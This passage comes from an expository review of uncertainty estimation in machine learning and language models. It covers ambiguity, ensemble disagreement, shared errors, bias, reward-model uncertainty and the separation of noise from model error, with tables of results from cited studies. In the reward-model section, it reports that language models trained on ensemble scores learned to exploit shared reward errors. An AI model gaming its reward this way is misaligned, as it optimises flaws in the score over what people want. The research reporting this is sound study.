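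There is similar evidence about disagreement between models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pooled several datasets and grouped the questions by how much one model's answers varied. When the answers varied little, disagreement between models was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but the difference shrank when they varied a lot. However, variation within one model is only an estimate of noise. It also rises when the model doesn't know the answer, so the result fits the theory but doesn't isolate ambiguity as the cause.

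### Whether knowing about the ambiguity helps

If the trouble is that nobody knows how ambiguous each question is, information about ambiguity should make uncertainty more useful. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with small networks that take uncertainty scores and predict whether an answer is wrong. The baseline used one network for all questions. The alternative trained one network for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and combined their outputs:

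error score = (1 − a) × score for unambiguous questions + a × score for ambiguous questions

Here a is either the true label (0 or 1) or a probability from a separate ambiguity predictor. The table shows the PRR for Qwen3 14B's answers.

| Dataset and input | Baseline | Predicted ambiguity | True ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, SAR | 0.525 | 0.539 | 0.543 |
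| AmbigQA, all measures | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all measures | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Some of the results on AmbigQA support the case that noise hides the model's own mistakes. The semantic entropy baseline had a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.54 on unambiguous questions and 0.30 on ambiguous ones, and adding true ambiguity labels raised the overall PRR from 0.421 to 0.471. One question was how many levels there are in Pac-Man. Both 256, the total, and 21, the point where the difficulty stops rising, are acceptable answers. The network that used only semantic entropy put the chance of an error at 73.8%, while a related version of the method that used predicted ambiguity put it close to zero.

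Oddly, though, predicted labels often helped more than true ones, and on TriviaQA they did so for every measure. Yet the ambiguity predictor was not good at predicting ambiguity. Its AUROC for this model was 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA, and it gave the Pac-Man question an ambiguity of 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability contains more useful information than a yes-or-no label.

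Another explanation is that the predictor detects errors as well as ambiguity. It takes uncertainty scores as input, so its output could carry information about mistakes unrelated to ambiguity. The results for iterative prompting on TriviaQA suggest this, since predicted labels nearly tripled its PRR while true labels didn't improve it at all. But the "true" labels came from a language model and may be poor. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from information about ambiguity.

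A third dataset contains yes-or-no questions on which published sources conflict, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. For the ambiguous questions, both "yes" and "no" count as correct, so the model can't be wrong. Using the true ambiguity labels raised the PRR for semantic entropy from 0.086 to 0.968, but only because the labels show which answers are certain to be counted as correct. The test set has only 100 questions.

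The gains also varied between models. For A²Search, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to recognise ambiguity, predicted labels raised the PRR of semantic entropy on AmbigQA from 0.488 to 0.555. They made almost no difference for two models tuned to give a wide range of valid answers, where the PRR went from 0.459 to 0.457 and from 0.545 to 0.542. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their networks' settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions on which they report results, which may inflate the scores.

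Ambiguity is hard to predict from a model's answers for the same reason that model error is. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, describe two ways in which missing knowledge distorts such estimates. A model that knows only the American version of *The Office* may give the same end year for the British one, so its answers don't show that "When did *The Office* end?" is ambiguous. Missing knowledge can also lead a model to answer two rewordings of a clear question differently, which makes the question look ambiguous. They instead had a model list the possible meanings of each question and measured how varied the meanings were, without collecting any answers. Across three benchmarks, this detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that use answers. Both figures are low, so users can't yet rely on either approach to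 identify ambiguous questions.

### Asking for every correct answer

MAQA had reached a more favourable conclusion before any of these studies. Yang and colleagues wrote 2,042 questions with more than one correct answer and compared them with single-answer questions on similar subjects. They found that entropy and consistency still helped to predict which answers were right. Entropy here measures how spread out the model's probabilities are for the first token (a word or part of one) of each answer. Consistency is the average similarity between five responses to the same question.

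Averaged over tasks and models, the AUROC of consistency was 0.787 on questions with one correct answer and 0.781 on questions with several. The AUROC of entropy fell from 0.664 to 0.612, and that of stated confidence from 0.624 to 0.594. Entropy did best on factual questions, where its AUROC fell from 0.749 to 0.682. On a commonsense task where the model had to pick the true statements from a list, it fell from 0.613 to 0.541, close to chance.

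The main difference from the later studies is that Yang and colleagues asked for all the correct answers at once. One question was who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. A model that knows the three judges might give a different name each time if asked for one of them. Asked for all three, it should give the same list every time, and only a model that is guessing will vary. Asking for the complete list gives a question with several correct answers a single correct response, which removes most of the noise that would otherwise affect consistency. Tomov and colleagues point out this difference and say that their theory doesn't cover cases where a model gives several answers together.

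The entropy result is harder to dismiss. A model that knows all three judges can still list them in any order, so its probability for the first name should be spread across them. Yang and colleagues found that the probability of each correct answer fell as the number of correct answers rose, but the combined probability of the model's top five choices stayed about the same. They infer that models rank the possible answers internally and concentrate probability on a few of them, which limits how much ambiguity can raise the entropy.

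An AUROC of 0.68 on factual questions is also close to the 0.57 to 0.67 that semantic entropy scored on AmbigQA*, although one study measured wrong answers and the other measured the distance from the true shares. Part of the disagreement is over whether to call such figures useful or a failure. If someone has time to check a tenth of a model's answers, choosing them with a measure at this level is better than choosing at random, but the measure can't support a claim that the unchecked answers are correct.

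When the user controls the wording, asking for a complete list is an easy remedy. It works well for questions with a short, fixed set of answers, such as the judges of a television show. It helps little with requests for a summary, a translation or code, which have too many acceptable responses to list.

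## The case that a model cannot see all of its own mistakes

Noise is one reason uncertainty can mislead a user who is looking for a model's mistakes, but it could still mislead them if every question had a single correct answer. Researchers estimate a model's lack of knowledge from the disagreement between the answers of several trained networks, or between several answers from one network. If all the answers contain the same mistake, the disagreement is zero.

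### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each observation of y has random noise with a variance of 0.01. Someone who doesn't know this fits a straight line to 1,000 observations. The curve is symmetrical, so the best line is flat, at a height of 1/3, the average of x². The table shows how much the lines vary when the person repeats the fit on many fresh samples.

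| x | True value | Best line | Squared bias | Variance between lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.00010 |
| 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.00025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.444 | 0.00055 |

Averaged over all values of x, the squared bias is 0.089 and the variance is 0.00025, so the disagreement between the lines accounts for only about 0.3% of the model error. The disagreement is also not always larger where the error is larger. The lines vary more at x = 0.58, where they are almost exactly right, than at x = 0, where they are 0.33 too high. With 10,000 observations, the variance would fall to a tenth of its size, but the bias would stay the same.

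In *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, Kato, Tax and Loog (2022) point out that the members of an ensemble normally come from the same class of models. If that class doesn't contain the true model, adding members won't help. They give the example of a self-driving car at a fork in the road. A model that assumes a normal distribution, which has a single peak, predicts the average of the two lanes and steers between them. Other models with the same assumption would do the same, so the mistake would not show up as disagreement between them.

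A neural network may be biased even though a theorem shows that a large enough one can represent almost any curve. Kato and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right curve, and that the network may need an impractical number of units.

### How bias gets counted as noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that training biases even very flexible networks. Because training data are finite, developers use regularisation techniques, such as dropout and early stopping, to keep a network from fitting the data too closely. These techniques smooth the predictions, which makes separately trained networks disagree less but can also pull all of their predictions away from the truth in the same direction.

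If the network also predicts a variance, the bias does appear in its uncertainty, but as noise, because the variance loss is lowest when the predicted variance includes the squared bias. At the centre of the curve above, the predicted variance would be 0.01 + 0.11 = 0.12, twelve times the true noise variance. A user who took it all for noise would conclude that no model could do better, although a curved model would remove nearly all of the error. Jiménez and colleagues add that remedies for the variance loss, including the one by Seitzer and colleagues, change how training proceeds but not this optimum.

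### Which variance each method measures

Disagreement can miss some of the variance too. A trained network depends on which examples happened to be in its training set, and on random choices during training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Jiménez and colleagues call the first kind of variation data uncertainty and the second procedural uncertainty. Together they make up the whole variance:

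variance = average over datasets of the variance between training runs + variance between datasets of the average prediction

In the earlier example, animals in photographs like this one weigh 10 kg on average. Suppose two networks trained on one sample of photographs predict 10 and 12 kg, and two trained on another sample predict 14 and 16 kg. Each pair of predictions has a variance of 1. The pairs' averages, 11 and 15 kg, have a variance of 4, so the total variance is 5. The overall average of 13 kg is 3 kg too high, which adds a squared bias of 9. The expected model error is therefore 14, but an ensemble trained on either sample has a disagreement of only 1.

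An ordinary ensemble measures only procedural uncertainty, because all its members train on the same data. Each member of a bootstrap ensemble trains on a different random sample of the dataset. This captures some of the data uncertainty, but no sample can include examples the dataset lacks. Other methods estimate a probability distribution over the weights of one network. Two of these, variational inference and the Laplace approximation, often cover only one of the many solutions that training could reach. None of these methods includes bias in its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

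Jiménez and colleagues simulated data from a known curve to measure what is missing. The curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is simple on the right, where the data are very noisy. The researchers drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each, so the variance across all 200 networks included both data and procedural uncertainty. The table compares this reference variance with the epistemic variance from several methods. The bias columns give the square of the average bias, which is a lower bound on the average squared bias.

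| Method | Variance, 100 points | Squared bias, 100 points | Variance, 500 points | Squared bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.018 | 0.487 | 0.013 |
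| Reference networks | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.002 |

With 100 training points, the ordinary ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance and a third of its own squared bias. Its worst errors were on the left, where it smoothed over the oscillations. Its members largely agreed there, and it predicted substantial noise although there was almost none. With more data, the noise estimates improved on the right but remained too high on the left.

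The Laplace approximation instead gave a variance about a hundred times the reference. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the curve. They advise users to treat epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on the error that better data or models could remove, but the Laplace result shows that an estimate can also be far too high.

A similar test used 1.2 million New York taxi trips, divided into 100 separate training sets, with five networks trained on each to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. The total variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. An ordinary ensemble trained on 1% of the trips had a variance of 0.0083, or 64% of the total and 86% of the procedural part. It underestimated the variance for roughly 70 to 80% of the test trips.

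Counting bias as noise mattered much less here. The ensemble's average noise estimate was 0.1222, 0.0004 away from the benchmark, although the gap was wider on trips where the model was more biased. However, the benchmark came from networks of the same kind trained on all the trips. Any bias those networks share with the ensemble would be in both figures, so the small gap doesn't rule out a larger shared error.

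### Reward models with known noise

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested disagreement on a task where they knew the noise exactly. A reward model reads a text and returns a score for how much people would like it. Developers train it on pairs of texts in which a person has marked the better one, then use its scores to train language models. The scores imply a probability that people prefer text A to text B:

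P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 for text A gives 0.73.

At five minutes each, 100,000 human comparisons between summaries would take one person about four years of full-time work. Gleave and Irving hoped to save labour by asking people to compare only the pairs where the model lacked knowledge. They made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained it on a random half of the comparisons. They then used the disagreement between the copies to choose 4,096 pairs of summaries for labelling. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

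The predicted probabilities matched how often people preferred each summary, so the total uncertainty was sound and poor calibration did not cause the failure. But people often disagree about summaries, and much more about some pairs than others, so high total uncertainty could simply reflect noise in their preferences. The failure suggested that disagreement between the copies was a poor guide to the model error.

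To test whether an ensemble's variance tracks its error, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They used this oracle to relabel the training pairs, so that a summary with a 70% chance of being preferred won with probability 0.7. They then trained new ensembles on these labels and measured model error as each prediction's KL divergence from the oracle's probability. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, variance explains only about 13% of the variation in error even at the higher correlation.

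Random test labels can't explain the weak correlation, because the comparison was with the oracle's probabilities. Randomness in training may still have weakened it, since a prediction with a high expected error can happen to land close to the truth. Even a perfect estimate of expected error could then have had a correlation below 1 with the actual error.

Gleave and Irving suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might work well enough, because the correlation rose with ensemble size. But much of that rise may have come from measuring the variance more precisely. If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, the typical chance error in an estimated variance is about 100% of the true variance with 3 members and 22% with 42. Going from 3 to 42 members removed most of this error, yet the correlation rose by only 0.11. Even an infinitely large ensemble, which would measure the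 variance exactly, would miss the mistakes that its members share.

### Whether shared pretraining is to blame

Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Starting from a pretrained model reduces the number of human labels needed only if each copy stays close to that model, which also keeps the copies close to one another. They suggested pretraining several smaller models separately but did not test the idea.

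In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. They then trained each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Eisenstein and colleagues then tested them on less familiar text by having one reward model choose the best of several generated answers and the others score its choice. Models from the same pretraining run as the first model rated the chosen answers more highly than models from different runs did, which suggests that they shared some of the first model's errors.

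Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs also guided language model training better than ensembles from a single run, and both did better than one reward model. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, but separate pretraining didn't remove all the shared mistakes. In one example, every member gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Language models trained on the ensembles' scores learned to exploit such errors, writing summaries that were too long when the scores rewarded quality and too short when the scores rewarded factual accuracy. The members still shared an architecture, learned from the same human comparisons, and were pretrained on data from the same collection of web pages.

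More recently, *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Two were ensembles, one was a form of Monte Carlo dropout, and one estimated a distribution over the weights of the final layer. Each method gave a range for the score of each text, and a preference counted as confident if the two texts' ranges didn't overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct preferences and penalises confident wrong ones:

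score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong preferences, and CT and CF are how many of each were confident. If a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and 20 wrong, 5 of them confidently, its score is 40/84 − 5/36, or 0.34.

No method in *RewardUQ* performed best in every test. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and models that developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs did better than general-purpose ones. Gains shrank as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in the larger models. The study didn't measure the correlation between uncertainty and a known model error, so it doesn't refute Gleave and Irving's result. All four methods also build their versions from a single pretrained model, so none of them avoids the suspected cause of that result.

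### Mistakes that different models share

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, even though they should have less in common than copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed two public collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, at least about double the baseline. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly known connection, but they gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

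Shared mistakes limit how accurate a vote among models can be. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

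*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from noise in the outcomes, since two perfect forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens. The gap between the models and the human forecasters is better evidence that the models share mistakes, provided the human correlations were calculated the same way on similar questions.

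### Wrong answers that never change

Most users can't train several large language models, so they sample several answers from one and check whether these agree. This fails if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted a model's wrong main answer as a stable error if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as it. They tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable errors as smaller models, or slightly more, so a larger share of their errors was stable.

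They then tested how well detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets. The probes use a model's internal activations and learn from labelled answers.

| Detector | Stable errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's own judgement of its answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
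| Probe on the model's activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes on this model and a second one | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails on stable errors almost by definition, since an answer that never changes has an entropy close to zero. The other detectors don't rely on repeated sampling, so their results are more informative. All of them did worse on stable errors, but the probes remained well above chance. The model's activations therefore contain some information about these mistakes that is missing from its answers.

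Adding a second model helped because stable errors often differed between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a stable error. This is compatible with the finding that models give the same wrong answer 42% or 60% of the time, because that finding counts only questions that both models get wrong. If the second model were wrong on a fifth of the first model's stable errors and gave the same wrong answer on half of those, the overlap would be 10%. A second model can therefore expose many stable errors, as long as it is right on most of those questions.

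A model may also give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it can otherwise answer correctly, as Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) showed in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then put each question in a different setting. One prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another described two students taking a test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. These settings led the models to give some wrong answers, and the study measured how certain those answers were.

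Simhi and colleagues set the threshold for certainty at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty above this threshold. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the wrong answers from the base version of Mistral 7B had a probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was as certain of its wrong answers as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

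These percentages cover only questions that the model could answer but got wrong when the prompt was altered, so they do not show how common confident errors are in general. Some wrong answers will also lie above any threshold unless certainty separates right from wrong perfectly. The recurrence of the same errors is stronger evidence. Simhi and colleagues divided the number of confident errors that appeared under both prompts by the number that appeared under either. When they measured certainty by probability, this overlap was roughly 18 to 36%, compared with 3 to 13% for random selections of wrong answers.

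Asking the same question in several settings could have helped find these errors. The models had answered correctly without the misleading setting, so their answers would have shown a disagreement that repeated sampling under one prompt missed. This wouldn't help if a model had learned a false answer and gave it in every setting. *HACK* (2025), a follow-up on confident errors, separates the two cases and notes that models in earlier studies may have been certain of wrong answers because they lacked the correct information.

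### The dispute over consistency and correctness

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a paper by Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) at the ICML machine-learning conference, concludes that the usual methods don't measure whether a model's answers are true. Semantic entropy and related methods compare the answers only with one another, so they score a model that always repeats one false answer the same as one that always repeats a true answer. Chen, Da and colleagues argue that asking a model whether its own answer is true has the same weakness, because the reply reflects only the model's existing beliefs. They exempt ensembles of separately trained models, which they consider too expensive for most users, and detectors trained on correctness labels, which they recommend.

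They also found that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. For each pair of methods, they took the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain, then divided the number of questions in both groups by the number in at least one. The results were between 0.08 and 0.22, while two random selections would give about 0.05. Semantic entropy and the model's judgement of its own answer overlapped least. The methods can't all be accurate measures of one quantity, though each could still predict some errors.

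One objection is that uncertainty should describe what a model believes, even if the belief is false. On this view, high confidence in a false answer is a fault in the model, but the uncertainty estimate is still accurate. Chen and colleagues accept that such an estimate is useful for research, but reply that it doesn't protect someone who needs to know whether an answer is correct. They add that researchers already judge uncertainty methods by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

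Another objection is that consistency works well enough in practice, since many tests report a high AUROC. Chen and colleagues answer that these averages hide confident errors, which are the most dangerous because users are least likely to check them. They cite Simhi and colleagues for the existence of such errors but give no figure of their own for how common they are. Some confident errors are unavoidable, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 1% of the answers to which it gives 99% confidence. Confident errors therefore show that uncertainty has failed only if they are more frequent than the stated confidence implies.

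Tan and colleagues' results help to show how much an average can hide. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so if s is the share of errors that are stable,

overall AUROC = s × AUROC for stable errors + (1 − s) × AUROC for varying errors

Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.45 on stable errors and 0.90 on varying ones. A model that makes 10 stable and 90 varying errors in 1,000 answers would have an overall AUROC of about 0.86. If a larger model made the same 10 stable errors but only 10 varying ones, the AUROC would fall to about 0.68. The larger model would be wrong a fifth as often, but its semantic entropy would be much worse at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones.

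This calculation weakens another objection, that larger models will solve the problem because they are better calibrated. Chen and colleagues reply that training on human preferences makes models sound confident whether or not they are right. The evidence is mixed on whether semantic entropy becomes less useful as models improve. On Goloburda and colleagues' questions with one correct answer, semantic entropy worked better for Llama 3.3 70B than for the three smaller models. It worked worst for GPT-4.1, but that model made too few mistakes for a precise estimate.

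## Whether noise and model error can be separated

Noise hides a model's mistakes only if the two can't be separated. If one estimate rose only with noise and another only with model error, someone looking for mistakes could ignore the first. The three views first disagree on whether this is possible. Kendall and Gal estimated each kind of uncertainty separately. Tomov and colleagues proved that model error can't be identified from a single prediction when the amount of noise is unknown, so any separation has to use further information, such as disagreement within an ensemble. On the third view, even a clean separation would miss the mistakes that all the ensemble's members share.

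### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

The usual split rearranges the formula for disagreement:

H(average prediction) = average H(single prediction) + mutual information

The left side is the total predictive uncertainty. The average entropy is meant to capture noise, because it averages the uncertainty in each member's own prediction. The mutual information is the disagreement between members, and is meant to capture lack of knowledge. It is how much the uncertainty about the answer would fall, on average, if we learned which member was right.

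Suppose an ensemble has two members, and one gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.6. Their average prediction is 0.75, which has an entropy of 0.562. The entropies of the two separate predictions are 0.325 and 0.673, which average 0.499. The mutual information is the difference between 0.562 and 0.499, or 0.063. The table compares the average entropy, which estimates noise, and the mutual information, which estimates model error, with the actual noise and model error for different true shares of cats.

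| True share of cats | Noise | Model error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as the first member predicts | 0.325 | 0.072 |
| 0.6, as the second member predicts | 0.673 | 0.054 |
| Mean of these two cases | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| 1.0, a clear photograph | 0 | 0.288 |

The split is correct on average if the truth is equally likely to match either member. If the photograph is clear but neither member has learned to recognise the animal, the noise estimate is high even though there is no noise, and the estimate of model error is less than a quarter of its true value.

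The formula can also make the two estimates rise together, because the same difference in raw scores counts as more disagreement when the members' probabilities are closer to 0.5. Suppose two members' raw scores for "cat" over "dog" always differ by 1. On a photograph where the scores average 4, the members give "cat" probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, and the mutual information is 0.002. Where the scores average 0, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and the mutual information is 0.030, about 14 times as high. The average entropy also rises, from 0.10 to 0.66.

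### How closely the two estimates agree

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested the split on real images. They evaluated 19 methods of estimating uncertainty on 13 tasks, mainly with ImageNet. Each method started from a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Twelve, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, give a spread of predictions for each image, which the formula can split.

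The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Images with a high noise estimate nearly always also had high disagreement. A second formula for the split gave similar results. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori had already reported in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) that the two estimates affect each other, although ensembles separated them best.

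Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether the estimates capture noise and lack of knowledge. For noise, they compared uncertainty with how much human annotators disagreed about each image, and almost all the methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46. For lack of knowledge, they measured whether uncertainty was higher on images with corruption that reduced accuracy by 27%. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* points out that noise estimates and disagreement among predictions were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, and also at predicting where annotators disagreed.

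Some of this correlation is unavoidable. ImageNet has relatively few training examples of the kinds of images people find ambiguous, so a network should have higher epistemic uncertainty on them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part by correlating annotator disagreement with the models' epistemic uncertainty, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. This figure is uncertain because it relies on one of the estimates being tested. Random errors in that estimate would lower the correlation, and the estimate would raise it if it partly measured data noise.

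Less correlated estimates are possible. Pairing an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, gave a rank correlation of only 0.15. But the Mahalanobis score could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images, and a low correlation is easy to achieve if one of the estimates contains little information about mistakes. The score was the best at detecting corrupted images, probably because its training included the same corruptions at the same strength, and it lost this advantage when the corruptions became stronger.

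### Whether valid estimates should correlate

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, argue that the high correlation does not prove failure. Suppose each estimate is a multiple of the quantity it is meant to measure, plus an unrelated error:

noise estimate = a × noise + error₁

knowledge estimate = b × lack of knowledge + error₂

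If a and b are positive, the covariance of the two estimates is ab times the covariance of noise and lack of knowledge. Valid estimates therefore have to correlate if ambiguous images are also the ones a network has learned least about. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, cite this proof as a reason to stop using correlation as the test of whether the estimates separate noise from lack of knowledge.

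The proof explains why the correlation is above zero but not why it is so high. The same two equations imply that

correlation of estimates = r₁ × r₂ × correlation of noise and lack of knowledge

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the estimates with their own targets. Neither can exceed 1, so the estimates can't correlate more strongly than the quantities themselves. If the true correlation is 0.45 and both estimates are excellent, with r₁ and r₂ at 0.9, they should have a correlation of about 0.36. A value of 0.78 or more would require the true correlation to be at least that high, or the estimates to share errors. The formula applies to ordinary correlations and the benchmark mainly used ranks, but the ordinary correlations were often high too.

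de Jong and colleagues also acknowledge that a useless separation, which reports the total uncertainty as both estimates, would produce a high correlation. Their argument therefore removes correlation as proof of failure without showing that the estimates succeed. They propose to test instead whether each estimate stays constant when only the other quantity changes.

### Changing the noise and the data separately

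To test whether noise and model error can be separated, de Jong and colleagues retrained networks many times. In one series they varied the amount of training data, which should change the disagreement but not the noise estimate. In another they gave random labels to a growing share of the training images, which should change the noise estimate but not the disagreement. They used the resulting loss of accuracy to measure how much the true model error or noise had changed.

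The table shows the results for an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. Each figure is the absolute value of the correlation between an estimate and the loss of accuracy.

| Estimate | Less training data | More label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.974 | 0.015 |
| Average entropy | 0.947 | 0.999 |

As intended, the mutual information rose as data became scarcer and hardly responded to label noise. The average entropy rose with both scarcity and noise, so a user could not take it as a measure of noise. However, because training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, each correlation comes from one run with only four amounts of data or four levels of noise.

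Kendall and Gal's method for classification, which predicts a variance for each raw score, did worse. On the smaller datasets, both of its estimates rose with label noise, and the epistemic estimate correlated at more than 0.72 with the resulting loss of accuracy. This weakens the case for that method, but not for the entropy split.

Pretraining can also make noise and model error harder to separate. When de Jong and colleagues built an ensemble for CIFAR-10 from a single pretrained network, its members disagreed very little, and each estimate had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the quantity it should have been independent of. For an ensemble trained from scratch, the correlation between disagreement and label noise was 0.31. The members of the pretrained ensemble started from the same weights, which Gleave and Irving suspected made reward models too similar.

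Toure and Stephens found a similar effect with networks that learn a distribution over their weights. They randomised 10% to 50% of the training labels and divided the percentage change in disagreement by the percentage change in average entropy. A ratio of 0 means label noise leaves disagreement unchanged, and a ratio of 1 means both estimates change by the same proportion. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was at most 0.04 when they trained the whole network this way, but 0.74 to 1.83 when they trained only a final part on top of a frozen pretrained network.

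They suggest that the high correlations in the earlier benchmark result as much from how the networks were trained as from the formula. This may be true for ImageNet, where the benchmark used pretrained networks. It explains the CIFAR-10 results less well because, according to de Jong and colleagues, those networks were trained from scratch and the correlation was still at least 0.93 for nearly every method.

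The results may differ because both retraining studies used averages over a whole test set, while the benchmark compared individual images. Average disagreement could stay constant as label noise rises even if, within each trained network, the images with the highest disagreement also had the highest entropy. The example with raw scores shows how this could happen. De Jong and colleagues accept that good separation between datasets doesn't guarantee good separation for individual inputs, which a user needs when deciding which predictions to check.

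### Tests with known noise and known uncertainty

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi (2026), compared uncertainty estimates with the correct values for individual inputs. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets, on subjects such as wine and aircraft noise, and created artificial values to predict by drawing a function at random from a known distribution and adding known noise. They could then calculate which functions remained plausible given the training data. Combining the 13 datasets with three kinds of function, four patterns of noise and two ways of covering the inputs gave 312 tasks.

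Their main measure of true epistemic uncertainty is the model error to expect, averaged over the plausible functions:

expected model error = variance of the plausible values + (prediction − their mean)²

Suppose the training data leave two equally plausible values for the average weight of an animal, 8 kg and 12 kg, and a network predicts 11 kg. The plausible values have a variance of 4, and the prediction is 1 kg from their mean, so the expected model error is 4 + 1² = 5. Averaging the two squared errors directly gives the same result, (3² + 1²) / 2 = 5. The variance of 4 comes from the shortage of data, and the remaining 1 comes from the network's failure to make the best use of the data it has, so it includes bias.

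Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The two best methods both put a Gaussian process on top of an ordinary network's output or in place of it. For every method, the epistemic estimate followed the variance of the plausible values more closely than it followed the expected model error. This is direct evidence that the estimates miss bias. The variance loss counts some of that bias as noise.

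Wizgall and colleagues also compared the estimates with the actual model error, the squared distance between each prediction and the function that generated the data, and found weak agreement for all the methods. Chance explains part of this, but the estimates are still less useful for finding the predictions with the largest model error than the figure of 0.69 suggests.

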